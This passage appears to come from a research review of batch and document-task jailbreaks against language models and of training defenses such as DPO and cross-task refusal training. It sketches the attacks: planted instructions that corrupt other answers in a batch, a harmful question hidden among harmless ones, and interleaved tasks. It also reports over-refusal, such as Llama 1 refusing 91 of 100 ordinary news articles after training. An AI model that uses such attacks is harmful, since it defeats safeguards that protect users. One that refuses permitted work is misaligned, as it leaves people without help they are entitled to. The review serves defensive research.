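Checking a document may offer a better trade-off than this suggests. Gupta and Tanwisuth used ordinary requests, which a model presumably assesses for harm anyway. If Chu and colleagues are right that models often translate a text without assessing it, telling them to assess it could make them more accurate as well as more cautious. Giving the same instruction with a mixture of hateful and harmless texts would test this. Gupta and Tanwisuth also gave the three most advanced models in their study only 28 to 30 requests each, so the results for current systems are rough.

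Defensive instructions may be less dependable for batches of questions. Yue and Yao tested attacks in which an instruction planted in a batch corrupts the answers to other questions. Telling the model to treat each question independently cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 69.8% to under 2%, but it did little for small open models. An attacker can also add an instruction to ignore the defense.

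A probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt worked better, detecting planted instructions with more than 95% accuracy. A probe in that position would probably do badly on harmful questions, because the signal of harm fades by the end of a long batch. Placing the probe at the end of each question should work better, since the signal is still strong there. This would judge the items separately and take little compute, but its false-alarm rate on real batches is unknown.

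Letting the model reason in writing before it answers makes the attacks somewhat less successful. In tests by Kim and colleagues on Qwen3 8B, it reduced the batch attack's success rate from 82% to 65%. The success rate of the attack that interleaves the words of two tasks fell from 86% to 68%.

### Training on batches

Kim and colleagues compared two methods of retraining Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 14B on 500 examples. Each example was a batch of four ordinary instructions with one harmful question at a random position.

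Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with ideal answers, making each word of those answers more likely. Here the ideal answer refuses the harmful question and answers the others, and the training data includes no examples of answers to avoid.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers to each prompt, one safe (*s*) and one harmful (*h*). Training minimizes

loss = −log *σ*( *β* [ log(*π*(*s*) / *π*₀(*s*)) − log(*π*(*h*) / *π*₀(*h*)) ] ),

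where *π* is the probability that the model now gives to an answer and *π*₀ is the probability that it gave before training. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how closely the model stays to its original behavior. The loss falls as the safe answer gains probability relative to the harmful one. It is a way of training on preferences without a separate reward model.

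The table gives attack success rates in percent for batches of twelve, averaged over different positions of the harmful question, apparently with one attempt per request.

| Training | Llama 3.1, JailbreakBench | Llama 3.1, StrongREJECT | Phi-4, JailbreakBench | Phi-4, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 49.2 | 28.3 | 34.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.8 | 29.8 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

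With DPO, the models evidently learned more than a template. DPO still worked on batches more than twice as long as those in training, and when math problems replaced the ordinary instructions. On Llama 3.1, it also reduced the attack's success rate to zero with coin-flip puzzles and with a mixture of question types.

Kim and colleagues infer the cause from the difference between the methods. They argue that the problem is a weakened preference for safe answers (the shrinking reward gap), which DPO restores. If the cause were only that safety training had contained no batches, they reason, then showing the models batches with ideal answers should have been enough, and it wasn't.

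The results fit that account but don't establish it, because DPO also gives the model more information. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both train the model on batches, but only DPO includes the harmful answer and lowers its probability. In an ideal answer to a batch of five, only one reply involves refusal, so most of the words in supervised fine-tuning don't train the model on safety. If the two answers in DPO contain the same four harmless replies, the effects of those replies largely cancel, and the training acts mainly on the one reply that differs. DPO could therefore work better because it trains the model more efficiently, whatever caused the weakness.

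More passes through the same data probably wouldn't have made supervised fine-tuning work, because Llama 3.1 went through the examples six times with that method and only twice with DPO. More varied examples might have helped, since there were only 500. A better test of the cause would be to apply DPO to single questions only and then try the attack. If that also stopped the attack, the models would have needed a stronger general preference for safe answers, not practice with batches.

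After retraining with DPO, the models still solved batches of harmless problems instead of rejecting every batch. On batches of twelve math problems, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.7%, and Phi-4's fell from 94.3% to 92.5%. On single problems, both models lost less than two percentage points.

Kim and colleagues say this confirms that the models learned to refuse selectively, but math problems are among the questions least likely to be refused by mistake. A fairer test would use batches of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The accuracy figures also don't show whether a model still answers eleven harmless questions when the twelfth is harmful. A model that rejected every such batch would have the same low attack success rate and math scores as one that refused only the harmful question.

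The tests also used the same attack before and after the training. Kim and colleagues leave to future work whether someone who knows about the defense could get around it, for instance by combining a batch with another jailbreak. The near-zero rates therefore show that the training stops this particular attack on two small models. They are weak evidence about whether it stops bundles that another model has blended together, which look quite different from a numbered list.

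### Training on document tasks

Developers need to know whether they must train a model to refuse harmful documents under every task or whether training it on one task protects the others. In their 2024 work on cross-task defense, Fu and colleagues trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 to refuse harmful documents under one task at a time, then measured the process rate under four other tasks. The table gives the average of those four rates, in percent, after training on 500 or 2,000 refusals.

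| Task used in training | Llama 1, 500 | Llama 1, 2,000 | Llama 2, 500 | Llama 2, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 57.5 | 22.0 | 38.0 | 46.3 |
| Sentiment | 41.8 | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.3 |
| Translation | 36.3 | 34.0 | 54.3 | 64.3 |
| Capital letters | 49.3 | 41.3 | 59.5 | 65.3 |
| Next sentence | 34.5 | 33.5 | 62.3 | 59.0 |

Refusal transferred between tasks. With 10 refusals in the training data, Llama 2 processed at least 93% of the harmful documents under the other tasks, so every figure in the Llama 2 columns is a large improvement. But the protection is far from complete, and adding refusals beyond 500 weakened it for four of the five training tasks.

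Fu and colleagues conclude that training on summarization, the most weakly aligned task, protects the others best. This holds for Llama 2 at both training sizes in the table. For Llama 1, it holds only with 2,000 refusals, and with 500, summarization was the worst choice of the five. Each average leaves out the task used in training, which slightly favors summarization because its average is the only one that excludes the hardest task.

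Spreading the same number of refusals over all five tasks worked better for the most stubborn one. After 500 refusals on restoring capital letters alone, Llama 2 still restored them in 75% of harmful documents. When the 500 covered all five tasks, the rate was 30%. (The caption of the table with these figures describes the documents as harmless, but the paper's discussion treats them as harmful.)

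Mixed training slightly reduced the number of harmless documents that Llama 2 would summarize and greatly reduced the number for Llama 1. The table shows how many out of 100 each model still summarized.

| Model and number of refusals | News, one task | News, five tasks | BeaverTails, one task | BeaverTails, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 500 | 82 | 29 | 92 | 83 |
| Llama 1, 2,000 | 28 | 9 | 62 | 54 |
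| Llama 2, 500 | 97 | 96 | 93 | 87 |
| Llama 2, 2,000 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 93 |

After training, Llama 1 refused to summarize 91 of 100 ordinary news articles. It did worst on news, even though the BeaverTails texts it was also tested on come from the same collection as some of the harmful training documents. It may have learned to refuse long documents in general, since the harmful ones in training averaged about 700 tokens and most of the ordinary instructions were probably much shorter.

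Fu and colleagues did not rerun their two-step attack on the retrained models. These models may resist it better, because a model that refuses to summarize a harmful document gives the attacker no first success to build on. But a safe text in the first two steps weakened refusal even more than a harmful one did, and training on single requests might not prevent that. Adding whole conversations to the training data, with a harmless task first and a refusal later, would address this more directly.

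### Refusing one item and answering the rest

Over-refusal seems to depend heavily on which other examples are included in training alongside the refusals. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) describes a small experiment on multiple-choice questions, another format that weakens refusal. Training only on refusals of harmful questions made the model refuse many harmless ones in the same format, apparently because it had learned to refuse based on the format itself. Adding matching harmless examples removed the problem and kept the gain in safety. The training batches that Kim and colleagues used always contained a harmful question, and this result suggests also including some batches that are entirely harmless and some with questions that only sound dangerous.

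The wording of the refusals matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the refusals in safety data into a stock statement, such as an apology, and a reason. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on both parts, it refused harmful requests but also harmless ones that resembled them. When it was trained on the reasons alone, it still refused harmful requests but answered harmless ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. Training on the stock statements seems to make a model react to surface features of a question. That would be an especially serious problem in a batch, where an opening apology can easily turn into a refusal of everything.

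Where the harm lies only in the combination, safety training has so far helped somewhat but made models refuse many more harmless questions. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests whether models refuse a harmful goal that they have to piece together from fragments. Two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model did better than the original, but their refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other. Neither version refused reliably when it had to infer the goal.

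A limited search found only one study, by Kim and colleagues, that trains a model to refuse single items within a batch. Newer grading methods would reward this behavior. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades helpfulness from 1, for an outright refusal that gives the user nothing, to 4, for a full answer. Partial help scores 3, so answering eleven of twelve questions should score well above rejecting the batch. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separately scores whether a response endorses something harmful and whether it gives usable help, because a single safe-or-unsafe label handles mixed responses badly.

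Training for safety and helpfulness together reduces the conflict between them but doesn't remove it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmless, borderline and harmful tasks, in single messages, long conversations and work with software tools. During this stage, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the earlier model, and compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later stage lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If each percentage is relative to the previous stage, the final model refused about 3.5% more harmful requests and answered 1.6% fewer harmless ones than the earlier model.
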